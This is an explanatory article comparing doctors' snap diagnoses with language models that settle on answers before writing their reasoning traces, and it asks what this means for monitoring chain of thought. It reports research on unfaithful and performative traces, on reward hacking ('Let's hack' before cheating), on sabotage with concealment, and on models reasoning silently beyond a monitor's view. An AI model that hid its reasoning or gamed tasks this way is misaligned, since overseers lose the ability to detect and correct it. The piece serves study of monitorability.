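# Answer-first reasoning in medical experts and AI models, and what it means for monitoring written reasoning

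## What it means to answer first and explain afterwards

Answer-first reasoning is reasoning that a person or machine produces after settling on an answer. Experienced doctors routinely recognize a disease within moments and explain their grounds later, in the patient's notes or to a student. Many large language models, the programs behind chatbots and AI agents, write a reasoning trace, also called a chain of thought (CoT), before their final answer. Sometimes the answer is already present inside the model before it writes the first word of the trace. Psychologists have been studying how doctors reach diagnoses since the 1970s, but the research on models is only a few years old. AI developers read traces to find out what their models are doing, and a trace written to fit a settled answer may be poor evidence of how the model reached it.

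### One rash, two explanations

*Hiding in Plain Sight*, by the dermatologist Weinberg (2009), describes a 65-year-old woman who went to an emergency department with two days of pain in her left lower back. Doctors diagnosed a muscle injury and sent her home. She returned the next day with shooting, burning pain. Laboratory tests and an abdominal scan came back normal, and the hospital admitted her. The following morning a different doctor took over, saw a blistering rash that covered exactly the area of her pain, and diagnosed shingles. The rash was more than a day old by the time she was admitted, but nobody had looked at her skin.

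Suppose this doctor now writes a competent justification for the diagnosis. The doctor might write that the blisters lie on one side of the body, in a dermatome, the strip of skin that a single spinal nerve serves, and that the patient had burning pain in the same strip before they appeared. She is over 50, an age when the chickenpox virus more often reactivates. Herpes simplex can look similar on the lower back, but it tends to recur, and she reports no earlier outbreak. A poison ivy rash would itch rather than hurt. So this is shingles. Every premise is true and the conclusion follows, but the doctor may have considered little of this before reaching the diagnosis.

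A language model given the same facts as text and asked to reason step by step could well write much the same paragraph, with the diagnosis at the end. Most readers would assume that the model also reached the diagnosis last. Whether they would be right depends on whether the model had already settled on the diagnosis before it began to write.

### Recognition, analysis and illness scripts

Psychologists distinguish recognition, which is fast retrieval of an answer from memory, from analysis, which is slow, conscious reasoning. The medical literature calls them System 1 and System 2, or Type 1 and Type 2. *Cognitive perspectives on maintaining physicians' medical expertise* (Caddick, Fraundorf and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a doctor who sees a thin, trembling, sweating patient with bulging eyes and a swollen neck and quickly thinks of an overactive thyroid. A doctor using analysis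 would instead order a test, rule out one disease, and choose the next test accordingly. In recognition, the doctor matches the patient either to one remembered patient or to a pattern abstracted from many.

Shingles is well suited to diagnosis by recognition. *Clinical Diagnosis of Herpes Zoster in Family Practice* (2007) reports that family doctors usually diagnose it on clinical grounds, without waiting for laboratory results.

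The doctor often retrieves an *illness script*, a stored pattern of a disease. *How cognitive psychology changed the face of medical education research* (Schmidt and Mamede, 2020) describes it as a mental scenario that covers the conditions under which the disease arises, the disease process, and the signs, symptoms and treatment options that follow. A script for shingles would include past chickenpox and advancing age, a virus reactivating in a nerve, and pain followed by blisters along the strip of skin that nerve serves. A few of these features in a patient are enough to bring the whole script to mind.

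Scripts take years to form. Medical students begin by explaining symptoms one at a time, through chains of cause and effect. As they work on real cases, these chains collapse into summary concepts. An expert thinks "sepsis" instead of tracing a patient's symptoms step by step from a contaminated syringe, as a student would. With more patients, the summaries turn into scripts that contain a lot of clinical detail and little about mechanisms. The causal knowledge remains available, and Schmidt and Mamede cite indirect measures suggesting that experts still use it unconsciously. An expert who diagnoses shingles and explains the mechanism afterwards may therefore be spelling out knowledge that unconsciously contributed to the diagnosis, rather than inventing an explanation.

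Recognition and analysis also work together. Rotgans (2015), in *It is time to progress beyond the System 1 versus System 2 dichotomy*, suggests that recognition always supplies the first hypothesis and that analysis weighs the alternatives when the doctor feels a need for it. The National Academies' *Improving Diagnosis in Health Care* (2015) calls the late stage of this work diagnostic verification, in which the doctor asks whether the leading diagnosis accounts for the signs and symptoms and fits the patient's physiology and risk factors, and whether one diagnosis is enough. A reader can't tell from the wording whether the sentence about herpes simplex in the shingles note came from such a check or is there because notes are supposed to contain such sentences.

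Recognition can go wrong when the setting changes. *Skin manifestations after immunisation with an adjuvanted recombinant zoster vaccine, Germany, 2020* covers 72 patients who developed skin problems after a shingles vaccination. General practitioners diagnosed shingles or chickenpox in 52 of them, but laboratory tests found the virus in only half of those 52. Two dermatologists agreed on shingles in 25 patients, all of whom had the virus, but could not agree on a diagnosis for 33 others. Researchers disagree about whether fast thinking or gaps in knowledge cause such errors.

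### How a model can hold an answer before it reasons

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. To choose the next token, it turns all the text so far into long lists of numbers and passes them through a series of layers. Each layer recalculates the numbers, mixing in information from earlier tokens. The last layer produces a probability for every possible next token. The program picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats the process. The lists of numbers computed between the input text and the final probabilities are the model's *internal activations*.

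In the shingles case, the model processes the entire description of the patient through all its layers before it writes any reasoning. Its activations may by then already contain a pattern that corresponds to "shingles", and it might well give the right diagnosis if made to answer immediately. A request for step-by-step reasoning makes it more likely to begin with "The pain is on one side", and the diagnosis can appear a hundred tokens later.

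Researchers look for such a pattern with a *probe*, a small classifier that reads information from activations. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, built a very simple one. They gave five models yes-or-no questions and recorded the activations at the last token before the trace. They then averaged the activations for questions that the model went on to answer "yes", did the same for "no", and subtracted one average from the other:

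w = mean(yes) − mean(no)

The result, w, is a direction in activation space. For a new question, the probe measures how closely the activations align with w (the cosine of the angle between them), and a high score predicts "yes".

Cox and colleagues report the probes' accuracy as an AUC, which is the chance that a probe scores a randomly chosen "yes" question higher than a randomly chosen "no" question. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The probes exceeded 0.9 in 14 of 20 pairings of model and task, but on logical deduction their AUCs were only 0.69 to 0.88. Written reasoning also helped most on this task, raising one model's accuracy from 65% to 90%, so the models seem to work out much of the answer as they write.

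A probe shows that information can be read from the activations, but not that the model uses it. So Cox and colleagues also pushed the activations along w while the model wrote, and answers flipped more often than when they pushed equally hard in an unrelated direction. This is good evidence that w influences the answer, but it does not prove that the answer was fixed beforehand, since the push acted on every token of the trace. The models were also small, with at most 9 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), and on a yes-or-no question a mild leaning can look much like a decision. It is harder to settle on a diagnosis in advance, because there are hundreds of possible diseases.

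It also matters at what point in the trace a probe is applied. *Why2Speak* (2026), a study of AI systems that may act or abstain, warns that activations taken after the trace may simply reflect what the model has just written. In its test, probes three-quarters of the way through the trace did about as well as a text-only baseline, at 0.64 to 0.68, while probes at the very end reached 0.976. The decision became readable late, so a researcher who had probed only at the end could easily have mistaken it for one made before the reasoning was written.

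### Three claims that people run together

When people say that a doctor or a model "answered first", they may mean any of these:

- The answer is printed before the explanation.
- The author held the answer before writing the explanation.
- The explanation has no effect on the answer.

An answer can be printed first without having been held first. Suppose the hospital's form has a box for the diagnosis at the top and a space for the grounds below. A trainee who does not recognize the rash starts with the grounds, works through the candidates while writing, and then goes back up to enter "shingles". A model can produce the same layout when it works the case out in its trace and then opens its reply to the user with the diagnosis. The user, who may never see the trace, reads the answer first. (If the model writes no trace and its first token is the diagnosis, the answer does come before any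 written reasoning, because a model cannot go back and fill in a box.)

An explanation can still change an answer that came first. Suppose the doctor recognizes shingles at once and, while explaining the diagnosis, begins to write "no earlier outbreaks". The doctor checks the record to be sure and finds three in the same place. Recurrence points to herpes simplex, so the doctor orders a viral culture and changes the working diagnosis.

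Cox and colleagues found that models mostly did not need the trace to reach their answers, but that a misleading trace could still change those answers. When the researchers replaced the trace with an ellipsis, the answer changed in at most 20% of cases for 18 of the 20 pairings. Answers changed more often when they substituted a misleading trace. On the task of spotting anachronisms, where traces added least to accuracy, the misleading trace made every model switch its answer more than half the time.

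Answer-first reasoning, strictly speaking, means holding an answer before writing out the reasoning. Cox and colleagues call such an answer *pre-committed*. The order in which the answer and reasoning appear on the page does not establish which came first. Even when the answer did come first, the written reasoning may still have affected the final answer.

### Faithful, sound, or useful to a monitor

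A trace is *faithful* if it correctly reports what produced the answer. An argument is sound if its premises are true and its conclusion follows from them. The doctor's note on the rash is sound, but it isn't faithful if the doctor simply recognized the pattern. "I saw at once that it was shingles" would be more faithful, but it wouldn't persuade anyone who doubted the diagnosis. An account can also be faithful when the reasoning it reports is bad. Caddick and colleagues describe an experiment in which trainee doctors tended to repeat an earlier patient's diagnosis when a new patient shared an irrelevant feature with the earlier one, such as having the same job. A trainee who gave the shared job as the reason for such a diagnosis would be reporting its cause accurately.

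Cox and colleagues distinguish two kinds of unsound trace: *confabulation*, in which the model states a false premise that supports its answer, and *non-entailment*, in which the premises are true but the answer does not follow. In one example, they pushed a model towards the wrong answer to a question about sport, and it wrote that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. A reader could catch that error by checking facts, but would have to check the logic to catch non-entailment.

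A trace can also be more or less useful to a *monitor*, a person or model that reads another model's trace, actions or outputs to detect error or misconduct. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) defines *monitorability* as the degree to which people can tell from the available evidence what an AI system is doing and whether it is working as intended. A monitor can do this without a full account of the model's thinking. If the trace on the rash contained the remark "the user already believes this is shingles, so agree", that sentence would help a monitor more than an accurate description of everything else.

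Researchers have begun to measure monitorability directly. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes scoring traces for legibility (whether a reader can follow them) and coverage (whether they contain the reasoning a person would need to reach the same answer). The shingles trace would score well on both even if the model had settled on shingles before writing a word. Both measures are worthwhile, but a high score is not evidence that the trace is faithful.

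### Why developers read traces at all

Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) make the standard case for reading traces in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a position paper by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, the UK institute and elsewhere. They accept that traces are incomplete but give two reasons to monitor them anyway.

One reason is that a model sometimes has to write out its reasoning. Almost all leading models use the transformer design, in which information moves only from earlier layers to later ones during each pass. A result from a late layer can reach an earlier one only if the model writes it out as a token and reads it back. A long enough chain of steps that depend on one another therefore has to pass through the trace, which serves as working memory. Korbak and colleagues expect that the most severe harms, such as sabotage that requires planning and concealment,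 will usually need chains of that length.

The other reason is propensity, meaning that models often think out loud even when they don't need to. Researchers have caught models writing "Let's hack" before cheating on a task. This habit helps with monitoring, but Korbak and colleagues warn that training pressure or a model's awareness of being monitored could weaken it. They say that when a task does not require written reasoning, a trace with no signs of misbehavior is not strong evidence of safety.

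Diagnosing shingles is a task of that kind for any model that can name the disease at once. The model's trace depends on propensity alone, as does any other trace for an answer the model could have reached without writing one.

Models can do a growing number of tasks without writing any reasoning, an ability researchers call *no-CoT capability*. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), AISI found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved, with no written working, mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), OpenAI links better pretraining and some architectural changes to stronger no-CoT reasoning, and expects that as models improve, they will become harder to monitor through their written reasoning. The argument from necessity still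 holds for tasks that need long enough chains of reasoning, but it covers fewer tasks than it did in 2025.

### Where doctors and models differ

A doctor who explains a diagnosis an hour later relies on memory, which Rotgans points out is prone to distortion. A model's trace stays in its input word for word while it writes the answer. According to Caddick and colleagues, doctors often never learn what became of a patient, so they can rely on a mistaken pattern for years. Developers score every attempt a reasoning model makes at a training problem, but, according to Korbak and colleagues, they usually score only the final answer and not the trace. Doctors also learn from the patients they see, whereas models learn first from enormous amounts of text, much of it written by people explaining conclusions they had already reached.

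Researchers also cannot read a diagnosis from a doctor's brain the way they can use a probe to read a model's upcoming answer from its activations. The closest example Schmidt and Mamede describe is a study of medical students learning to interpret chest X-rays, in which activity at the front of the brain fell as the students gained experience with a case. That fits a shift towards recognition, but it cannot show which diagnosis a student had in mind, or when. Researchers have to infer from doctors' timing, behaviour and spoken reports what they can measure more directly in a model, so any claim that the two are alike needs evidence from both.

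## Timing studies of doctors and models

Researchers can test how early people have an answer by asking for it before they finish thinking. They have asked doctors to guess a diagnosis at the start of a visit, shown them X-rays for a fraction of a second, and timed them as they worked through written cases. With models, researchers cut the reasoning trace short and make the model answer immediately. Early answers are common in both doctors and models, especially on easy or familiar questions.

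### How soon doctors have a diagnosis

Doctors often think of the right disease as soon as they hear the chief complaint, the patient's stated reason for coming. *The contribution of different components of the clinical encounter* (1988) found that in 119 primary care visits, the chief complaint alone led doctors to a correct hypothesis 78% of the time. The history, the account of the illness that a doctor draws out by questioning, did so in another 16% of visits. Physical examination and urgent laboratory tests rarely suggested the right disease but were more useful for ruling out alternatives. However, a doctor can think of the right disease without having settled on it. A doctor who hears "pain in my lower back" may think of a strained muscle, a kidney stone and shingles without yet favouring any of them.

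Emergency doctors seem to work with a list of this kind. Pelaccia, Tardif and colleagues (2014), in *How and When Do Expert Emergency Physicians Generate and Evaluate Diagnostic Hypotheses?*, recorded doctors with head-mounted cameras during real emergencies, then interviewed them as they watched the recordings. The doctors came up with an average of five hypotheses per patient, about 25% of them before meeting the patient and 75% in the first five minutes. They then ranked the hypotheses, usually without conscious effort, but did not completely confirm or reject any until test results arrived. The timings rely on the doctors' memories, though the video helped prompt them.

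Verdon, Junod and colleagues (2010), in *Predictive ability of an early diagnostic guess*, instead had 58 general practitioners in western Switzerland write down a single guess at the cause of a patient's chest pain before taking a history or examining the patient. The guess matched the diagnosis that stood after 12 months of follow-up in 51% of 626 patients, counting as misses the 185 patients for whom the doctors made no guess. When they did guess, they were right for 319 of 441 patients, or 72%. Across all 626 patients, accuracy rose to about 63% after the history, 74% after the physical examination and 82% by the end of the visit.

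The task was easier for the Swiss doctors because they already knew 569 of the patients, and because the researchers sorted all the diagnoses into six broad groups, such as heart and circulation or muscle and bone, so a match did not necessarily require the exact disease. But emergency doctors in a hospital did about as well with less information. In *Accuracy of 'My Gut Feeling'*, Cabrera, Thomas and colleagues (2015) gave them the patient's age, sex, complaint and vital signs and let them observe the patient for at most 30 seconds. The doctors named the correct diagnosis 54% of the time, and fully qualified specialists did no better than trainees. Cabrera and colleagues consider this too low for a final diagnosis, but good enough as a starting point for the slower assessment.

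### What doctors can tell at a glance

Some judgments take much less than 30 seconds. In *The influence of viewing time on visual diagnostic accuracy*, Monteiro, Sherbino and colleagues (2024) showed doctors chest X-rays and electrocardiograms (tracings of the heart's electrical activity) for 175 milliseconds to one second, and asked whether each was normal. The doctors detected 78% of the abnormal X-rays and 67% of the abnormal electrocardiograms. In a second experiment, they had up to 20 seconds, enough time to also give a diagnosis, and overall diagnostic accuracy was 74% for both kinds of image.

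Doctors' accuracy hardly changed between 5 and 20 seconds of viewing, according to *Diagnostic reasoning and cognitive error in emergency medicine*, a 2024 review by some of the same researchers (Pelaccia, Sherbino and colleagues). With longer viewing, doctors caught slightly more of the abnormal images but also called more of the normal ones abnormal.

At 175 milliseconds the doctors only had to notice that something was wrong, which is much easier than naming the disease. Even this takes training. In *Spotting lesions in thorax X-rays at a glance*, radiologists classified X-rays well above chance after 200 milliseconds, while medical students did no better than guessing.

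Doctors can also name a disease quickly when the clues are good. In *How doctors diagnose diseases and prescribe treatments*, Melo, Gusso and colleagues (2017) put primary care doctors in a brain scanner and showed them three written clues, such as "high fever", "productive cough" and "pulmonary condensation" for pneumonia. The doctors had to say the first disease that occurred to them, without waiting for all the clues. In a comparison task, they named an animal or object from clues such as "meow", "domestic animal" and "black fur". Diagnosing took an average of 3.76 seconds and naming took 3.50, a small but statistically significant difference, and the two tasks engaged very similar brain areas. Across both tasks, the doctors answered about a second sooner when the first clue was highly specific (3.12 seconds against 4.15).

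These times are for retrieving a disease name under easy conditions. The researchers chose clues that pointed to one disease, and errors and missing answers together came to only about 6%. A doctor in a clinic has to find the clues first. Melo and colleagues saw activity in the brain's attention network fall after a highly specific clue. They suggest that this drop may contribute to premature closure, in which a doctor accepts a diagnosis before checking it adequately, but their experiment did not test whether the drop led to mistakes.

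### Faster diagnoses are more often correct

When researchers simply record how long doctors take, faster diagnoses tend to be more accurate, which is evidence that quick recognition isn't careless. Sherbino, Dore and colleagues (2012), in *The relationship between response time and diagnostic accuracy*, gave 25 written cases to 75 Canadian medical graduates who had just sat a licensing examination. Longer response times went with lower accuracy (correlation −0.54). The pattern held in 23 of the 25 individual cases and remained after adjusting for the graduates' examination scores.

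*The relationship between time to diagnose and diagnostic accuracy* (Staal, Alsma and colleagues, 2021) compared the time each doctor took on correct diagnoses with the time the same doctor took on wrong ones. The 117 participants were residents (doctors in specialist training), and each diagnosed eight written cases. They took 115 seconds on average when they were right and 129 seconds when they were wrong. Because each doctor was compared only with themselves, the link between speed and accuracy cannot come only from better doctors working faster.

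Staal and colleagues set out to study availability bias, the tendency to give a diagnosis because it comes easily to mind. Before the test, they showed residents cases that resembled some of the test cases but had a different diagnosis. This produced no measurable bias, but some residents did repeat the earlier diagnosis. They averaged 115 seconds on those wrong answers, the same as on correct ones, and 136 seconds on other errors. The difference between the two kinds of error was not statistically significant and comes from only 28 residents. If it is real, a supervisor could not identify the repeated diagnoses by how long they took.

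### Why easy cases confound the link

Neither Sherbino and colleagues nor Staal and colleagues controlled how long the doctors spent, and easy cases are both quicker to diagnose and easier to get right. This alone can make correct diagnoses faster on average. Suppose a doctor spends 60 seconds on each of ten easy cases and gets nine right, then spends 150 seconds on each of ten hard cases and gets five right. The correct diagnoses took 92 seconds on average and the incorrect ones 135, a difference of 43 seconds, even though correct and incorrect diagnoses took the same time within each group.

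Sherbino and colleagues partly avoid this problem by looking at one case at a time, so that everyone faces the same patient. But the same patient can be easier for some graduates than for others. In 19 of the 25 cases, graduates with more experience of the disease were more accurate. Someone who has seen ten patients with shingles will probably diagnose the eleventh faster and more reliably than someone who has only read about it.

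Staal and colleagues control for differences between doctors, but a resident's right and wrong answers still come from different cases, and residents rated the cases they got right as less complex. The researchers doubt that difficulty explains the whole result, because the residents judged their own accuracy poorly. That argument is weak, because a hard case can slow a doctor down whether or not the doctor realizes that the answer is wrong.

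Extra time may help on hard cases even when slower answers are less accurate overall. Graber, Hess and colleagues (2012) examined the keystroke records of 500 residents on the 80 diagnosis questions of a certification examination. The residents answered easy questions faster. On the harder questions, those who spent longer on their first answer tended to get more right, after an adjustment for ability. To separate the effect of time from that of difficulty, researchers need to run trials in which they tell some doctors to slow down and others not to.

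### Cutting a model's trace short

Lanham, Chen and colleagues introduced the equivalent test for models in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023). They called it "early answering", but it is now usually called forced answering. They had a 175-billion-parameter model write its full trace and recorded its answer. They then cut the trace to nothing, to the first sentence, to the first two sentences and so on, and made the model answer from each shortened version. If the model gives the same answer with no trace as with the full one, the trace did not change the answer.

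How often the trace changed the answer depended heavily on the task. It did so less than 10% of the time on two sets of grade-school science questions and one of elementary science, but more than 60% of the time on algebra word problems. The trace helped little on the science questions, and the model scored 96% on the easiest set with or without it. On algebra, the model scored 28% without a trace and 43% with one.

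A trace can also change many answers without improving them. On a set of logic questions, the trace raised accuracy by only one percentage point, yet by Lanham and colleagues' measure, the model's answers depended on it more than in any other task except algebra. An unchanged score is therefore poor evidence that a model had its answers in advance, and researchers have to compare the answers one by one.

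### Three ways to read the same partial trace

Forced answering shows what a model would answer at a given point, but a person reading the trace cannot see that. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) measured the gap between that answer and what a reader can tell from the trace. It tested two large open-weight models, DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and OpenAI's GPT-OSS (120 billion). The models answered four-option questions from MMLU-Redux, which has examination questions in 57 subjects and mostly tests recall, and GPQA-Diamond, which has 198 graduate-level problems in biology, physics and chemistry.

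Each model first wrote a complete trace and chose an option. The researchers then took the trace up to some intermediate point and tried to predict that choice in three ways:

- Forced answering: they closed the trace at that point, opened an answer field, and read off the probability that the model gave to each of the four letters.
- An attention probe: they trained a probe that takes in the activations for all the tokens so far and learns which ones to weight most heavily.
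- A monitor: they gave the text of the partial trace to another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and asked which option the author was heading for. They told it not to solve the question itself, and to reply "N/A" if the text did not yet lean towards an option.

The target was the option the model finally chose, whether or not it was correct. Averaged over the length of DeepSeek-R1's MMLU-Redux traces, the attention probe predicted this option 88% of the time, compared with 32% for a simpler probe that read one token at a time. A powerful probe might in principle solve the questions itself instead of reading the model's answer, so the researchers also trained one on random labels, and it reached 28%, about what guessing would give.

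On MMLU-Redux, forced answering and the probe were accurate from the start of the trace, while the monitor reached similar accuracy only later. Boppana and colleagues call such text performative because it reads as deliberation although the model is already confident. In one example, DeepSeek-R1 was asked what the term "New World Order" meant. The probe gave option B a probability of over 90% before the first word of the trace. The model then wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, but the probe's reading did not change.

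To put a number on this, the researchers plotted the accuracy of each method against position in the trace, smoothed the curves, and compared their slopes in steps of 5% of the trace:

performativity = average of |slope of probe accuracy − slope of monitor accuracy|

Suppose the probe's accuracy rises steadily from 0.85 to 0.95 over a whole trace while the monitor's rises from 0.30 to 0.95. The slopes are 0.10 and 0.65, so performativity is 0.55. If both rise at the same rate, it is 0. Boppana and colleagues also calculated the measure with forced answering in place of the probe:

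| Model and questions | Probe against monitor | Forced answering against monitor |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU-Redux | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS, MMLU-Redux | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS, GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

DeepSeek-R1's results differed sharply between the easy and hard questions. On the graduate-level problems, its answer emerged gradually, and the monitor's accuracy rose along with it. GPT-OSS fits the pattern less well, because its score on the hard questions is still about half its score on the easy ones.

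Because the measure compares slopes, it misses a constant gap between the probe and the monitor. A probe that stayed 20 points ahead throughout would score 0, even though the monitor would be missing something the whole time. On GPQA-Diamond, the probe and forced answering did stay somewhat ahead of the monitor. Part of the early gap may also come from the monitor's instructions, since Boppana and colleagues told it that "N/A" was better than guessing too early. A monitor more willing to guess might have identified some of the answers sooner.

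### Model size, backtracking and stopping early

Larger models reached their answers earlier in the trace. Boppana and colleagues repeated the MMLU-Redux test on four smaller models, with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, that DeepSeek had trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs. Averaged over the trace, the probe's accuracy was 55% for the smallest and 73% for the largest, compared with 88% for DeepSeek-R1. The smallest model's answer was close to unreadable at the start and became clear only in the second half. A large model may be able to recall an answer that a small model has to work out, which fits with the growth in what models can do without writing any reasoning.

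Traces often contain phrases such as "wait" or "let me reconsider". If these phrases were only for show, they should be as common when the model is confident as when it is unsure. Boppana and colleagues had Gemini mark every point where DeepSeek-R1 backtracked, reconsidered or expressed a sudden realization. In 215 of the 522 traces, the probe's confidence started at 90% or more and never fell below that. These traces had 0.020 such points per step, against 0.045 in the rest. For GPT-OSS, the corresponding rates were 0.053 and 0.096.

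A change of course in a trace is some evidence of real uncertainty, but it is weaker evidence than the abstract suggests. According to the abstract, these turns appear "almost exclusively" in traces with large shifts in belief, yet confident traces still contained almost half as many per step. The turns also did not reliably coincide with changes inside the model. On MMLU-Redux, DeepSeek-R1 was twice as likely to reconsider within ten steps of a large change in the probe's reading as at other times, but on GPQA-Diamond this link disappeared. In GPT-OSS, the written turn sometimes seemed to come before the internal change. A monitor therefore cannot conclude from "wait, actually" that the model's belief changed at that moment.

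The researchers then used the probe to decide when to stop each DeepSeek-R1 trace. Stopping as soon as the probe reached 95% confidence saved 68% of the tokens on MMLU-Redux and kept 97% of the original accuracy. On GPQA-Diamond, a threshold of 80% saved half the tokens and also kept 97%. Most of the text after those points made no difference to the score, but the small loss suggests that some of it was still correcting errors.

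### How well the finding holds up elsewhere

Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) found early answers on other tasks in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*. They tracked the probability of each answer after every step of a trace, in several families of reasoning models. The models typically made a series of temporary guesses and then, often in a single step, switched to a stable answer well before the trace ended. Stopping at that point shortened traces by up to 55% with little effect on performance.

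*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) applied forced answering to questions about future events. On 67% of the test questions, the model's immediate answer matched the answer it usually gave after reasoning. Reasoning raised accuracy by only 1.9 percentage points and mainly concentrated probability on the option that was already leading.

An attempt to repeat the *Reasoning Theater* result on a smaller model failed. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) used the same kind of questions and one of the same models, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs. A quarter of the way through the trace, a probe recovered the final answer 29% of the time, compared with 27% for always guessing the most common letter. At the end of the trace, the probe's accuracy was 92%. The researchers do not regard this as a contradiction, and model size may explain part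 of the difference, since the smaller models in *Reasoning Theater* also had their answers later.

The same experiment showed a more general problem, which is that the probe was mostly detecting what the model was about to write. Just before the model first mentioned an option that it would later reject, the probe picked out that option 79% of the time and the final answer only 30% of the time. A researcher who saw only a confident reading could easily mistake the option the model was about to discuss for one it had already chosen. This explanation is less likely for the "New World Order" trace, where the reading stayed on option B while the model discussed all four options.

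A model's early answer may also change later. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) made models answer at successive points in written-out calculations. The answers changed a good deal and usually became stably correct only near the end. The paper therefore counts a model as committed only from the point where its forced answer is correct and stays correct at every later check. This is a better test than a single confident reading, and it catches cases where the model has the right answer, loses it and recovers it.

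*The Image Still Has a Say* (2026) applied a similar rule to image questions that models had answered wrongly. Before the trace, the correct option was slightly ahead on average. By a quarter of the way through, the wrong option had overtaken it, and it stayed ahead to the end. The early part of the trace therefore moved the models toward a wrong answer they had not started with.

### Where the two fields agree

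Doctors and models both answer early when the question is familiar or easy. Medical graduates were more accurate on diseases they had encountered before, and the doctors in Melo and colleagues' study answered sooner when the first clue was specific. DeepSeek-R1's answers were readable from the start on questions that tested recall, but became readable only gradually on problems that took several steps. A radiologist can sort X-rays at a glance, while a medical student given the same glance has to guess. Similarly, a large model can already have an answer that a small one still has to work out.

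The chest-pain study comes closest to forced answering, since both collect answers at several points and compare them with a later one. But the Swiss doctors learned new facts from the history and the examination between guesses, so their rise from 51% to 82% reflects both new information and further thought. A model has the whole question before it begins its trace, so any change in its forced answer comes from its own processing. The image experiments are closer to the model's situation, because the X-ray stays the same however long the doctor looks at it. Extra seconds of viewing also added little in those experiments.

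The Swiss doctors could also decline to guess, and did so for 30% of patients. Forcing a model to answer always produces a letter, even when no option is clearly more probable than the rest, so the answer can look more settled than it is. Researchers can reduce this problem by reporting the probabilities behind the letter. Asking a doctor for an early guess may fix that guess in the doctor's mind, as Cabrera and colleagues warn about their own design. With a model, researchers can avoid this by forcing the answer from a copy of the trace, which leaves the original unchanged.

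The percentages from the two fields are not comparable. The 51% in the chest-pain study is agreement with the best diagnosis available a year later, while the 88% in *Reasoning Theater* is agreement with the model's own final choice, whether or not that choice was correct.

### What timing cannot show

If a model gives "shingles" at every point where researchers force an answer, the rest of the trace may be padding, or it may contain a real check for herpes simplex that happened to confirm the diagnosis. The answer stays the same in both cases, so researchers can't use timing to distinguish them. Timing also doesn't show what would have happened if the check had turned up three earlier outbreaks in the same place.

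Later reasoning can change the answer. Boppana and colleagues describe a question about a line of code in Python 3, on which DeepSeek-R1 initially favoured the answer that would be right in Python 2. The probe's confidence in that answer climbed to 90%. At step 38 the written reasoning addressed the difference between the two versions, and both the text and the probe's reading moved to the correct option. Stopping the model at 90% would therefore have produced a wrong answer. The medical residents studied by Graber and colleagues also revised their answers, on 12% of questions. They were almost twice as likely to correct a mistake as to change a right answer to a wrong one, except when weaker residents faced complex questions.

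Lanham and colleagues point out that reasoning written after the conclusion can still be faithful. For example, a doctor may recognize a rash by its position and later give that position as the reason. *Drop the Act* (2026) therefore uses forced answering only to test whether the model keeps writing after its answer is available. It treats the logic of the trace and its effect on the answer as separate questions.

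Timing alone cannot establish cause, so researchers have to interfere with the model to test for it. In *Therefore I am. I Think* (2026), Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues pushed models' activations against decisions that a probe could read early. This changed what the models did in 7% to 79% of examples, depending on the model and the benchmark.

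## Studies that compare explanations with behaviour

Researchers can also check an explanation against its author's behaviour. If a doctor says the position of a rash led to the diagnosis, then seeing the same rash elsewhere on the body should make the doctor less sure. If it doesn't, the explanation is wrong, even if it sounds sensible. Psychologists ran such experiments on people long before anyone could run them on language models.

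### What people say influenced them

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) argued that people often cannot report what influenced their judgments. In one experiment, 52 shoppers picked the best of four pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. The pairs were identical. Shoppers chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost, but nobody gave position as a reason. When the researchers asked directly whether position had mattered, nearly everyone said it had not.

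"Telling More Than We Can Know" (1977) describes an experiment in which students memorized pairs of words and later named examples of various categories. Those who had learned "ocean-moon" were more likely to name Tide as a detergent. Across eight such cues, learning the related word pairs doubled the share of target answers from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students could still recall the pairs, but they almost never mentioned them when explaining their answers. They said instead that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mothers used it.

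Nisbett and Wilson also drew on an older experiment by Maier, which is closer to diagnosis because people had to solve a problem: how to tie together two cords that hung too far apart to hold at once. When people got stuck, Maier casually set one cord swinging. They then typically took less than 45 seconds to tie a weight to a cord and swing it like a pendulum. Fewer than a third later mentioned the hint. Those who had first seen a useless hint, a weight twirling on a cord, all credited that one and denied that the real hint had helped.

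Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their behaviour by judging which causes seem plausible, without drawing on any memory of the process behind it. They gave students a passage from a novel, with or without a description of a baby's messy crib. The description had no detectable effect on the passage's emotional impact, but 86% of the students who read it said it increased the impact. Students who had not read it predicted much the same effect, so the readers' reports probably didn't come from their experience of reading it. On this view, people report a cause correctly when the real cause happens to be a plausible one.

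Nisbett and Wilson acknowledge limits to their experiments. They chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong, although their own predictions were no better than their subjects' reports. Some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. The researchers also asked their questions after the event, so the results do not show what people could report during a task.

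### Thinking aloud

Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, replied that the reliability of verbal reports depends on what researchers ask for and when. People who think aloud during a task voice the information they are attending to, which is held in short-term memory. People who give reasons afterwards may never have attended to the information the question requires, in which case they have to infer it. The shoppers probably never thought about the position of the stockings, so they had nothing to remember when asked.

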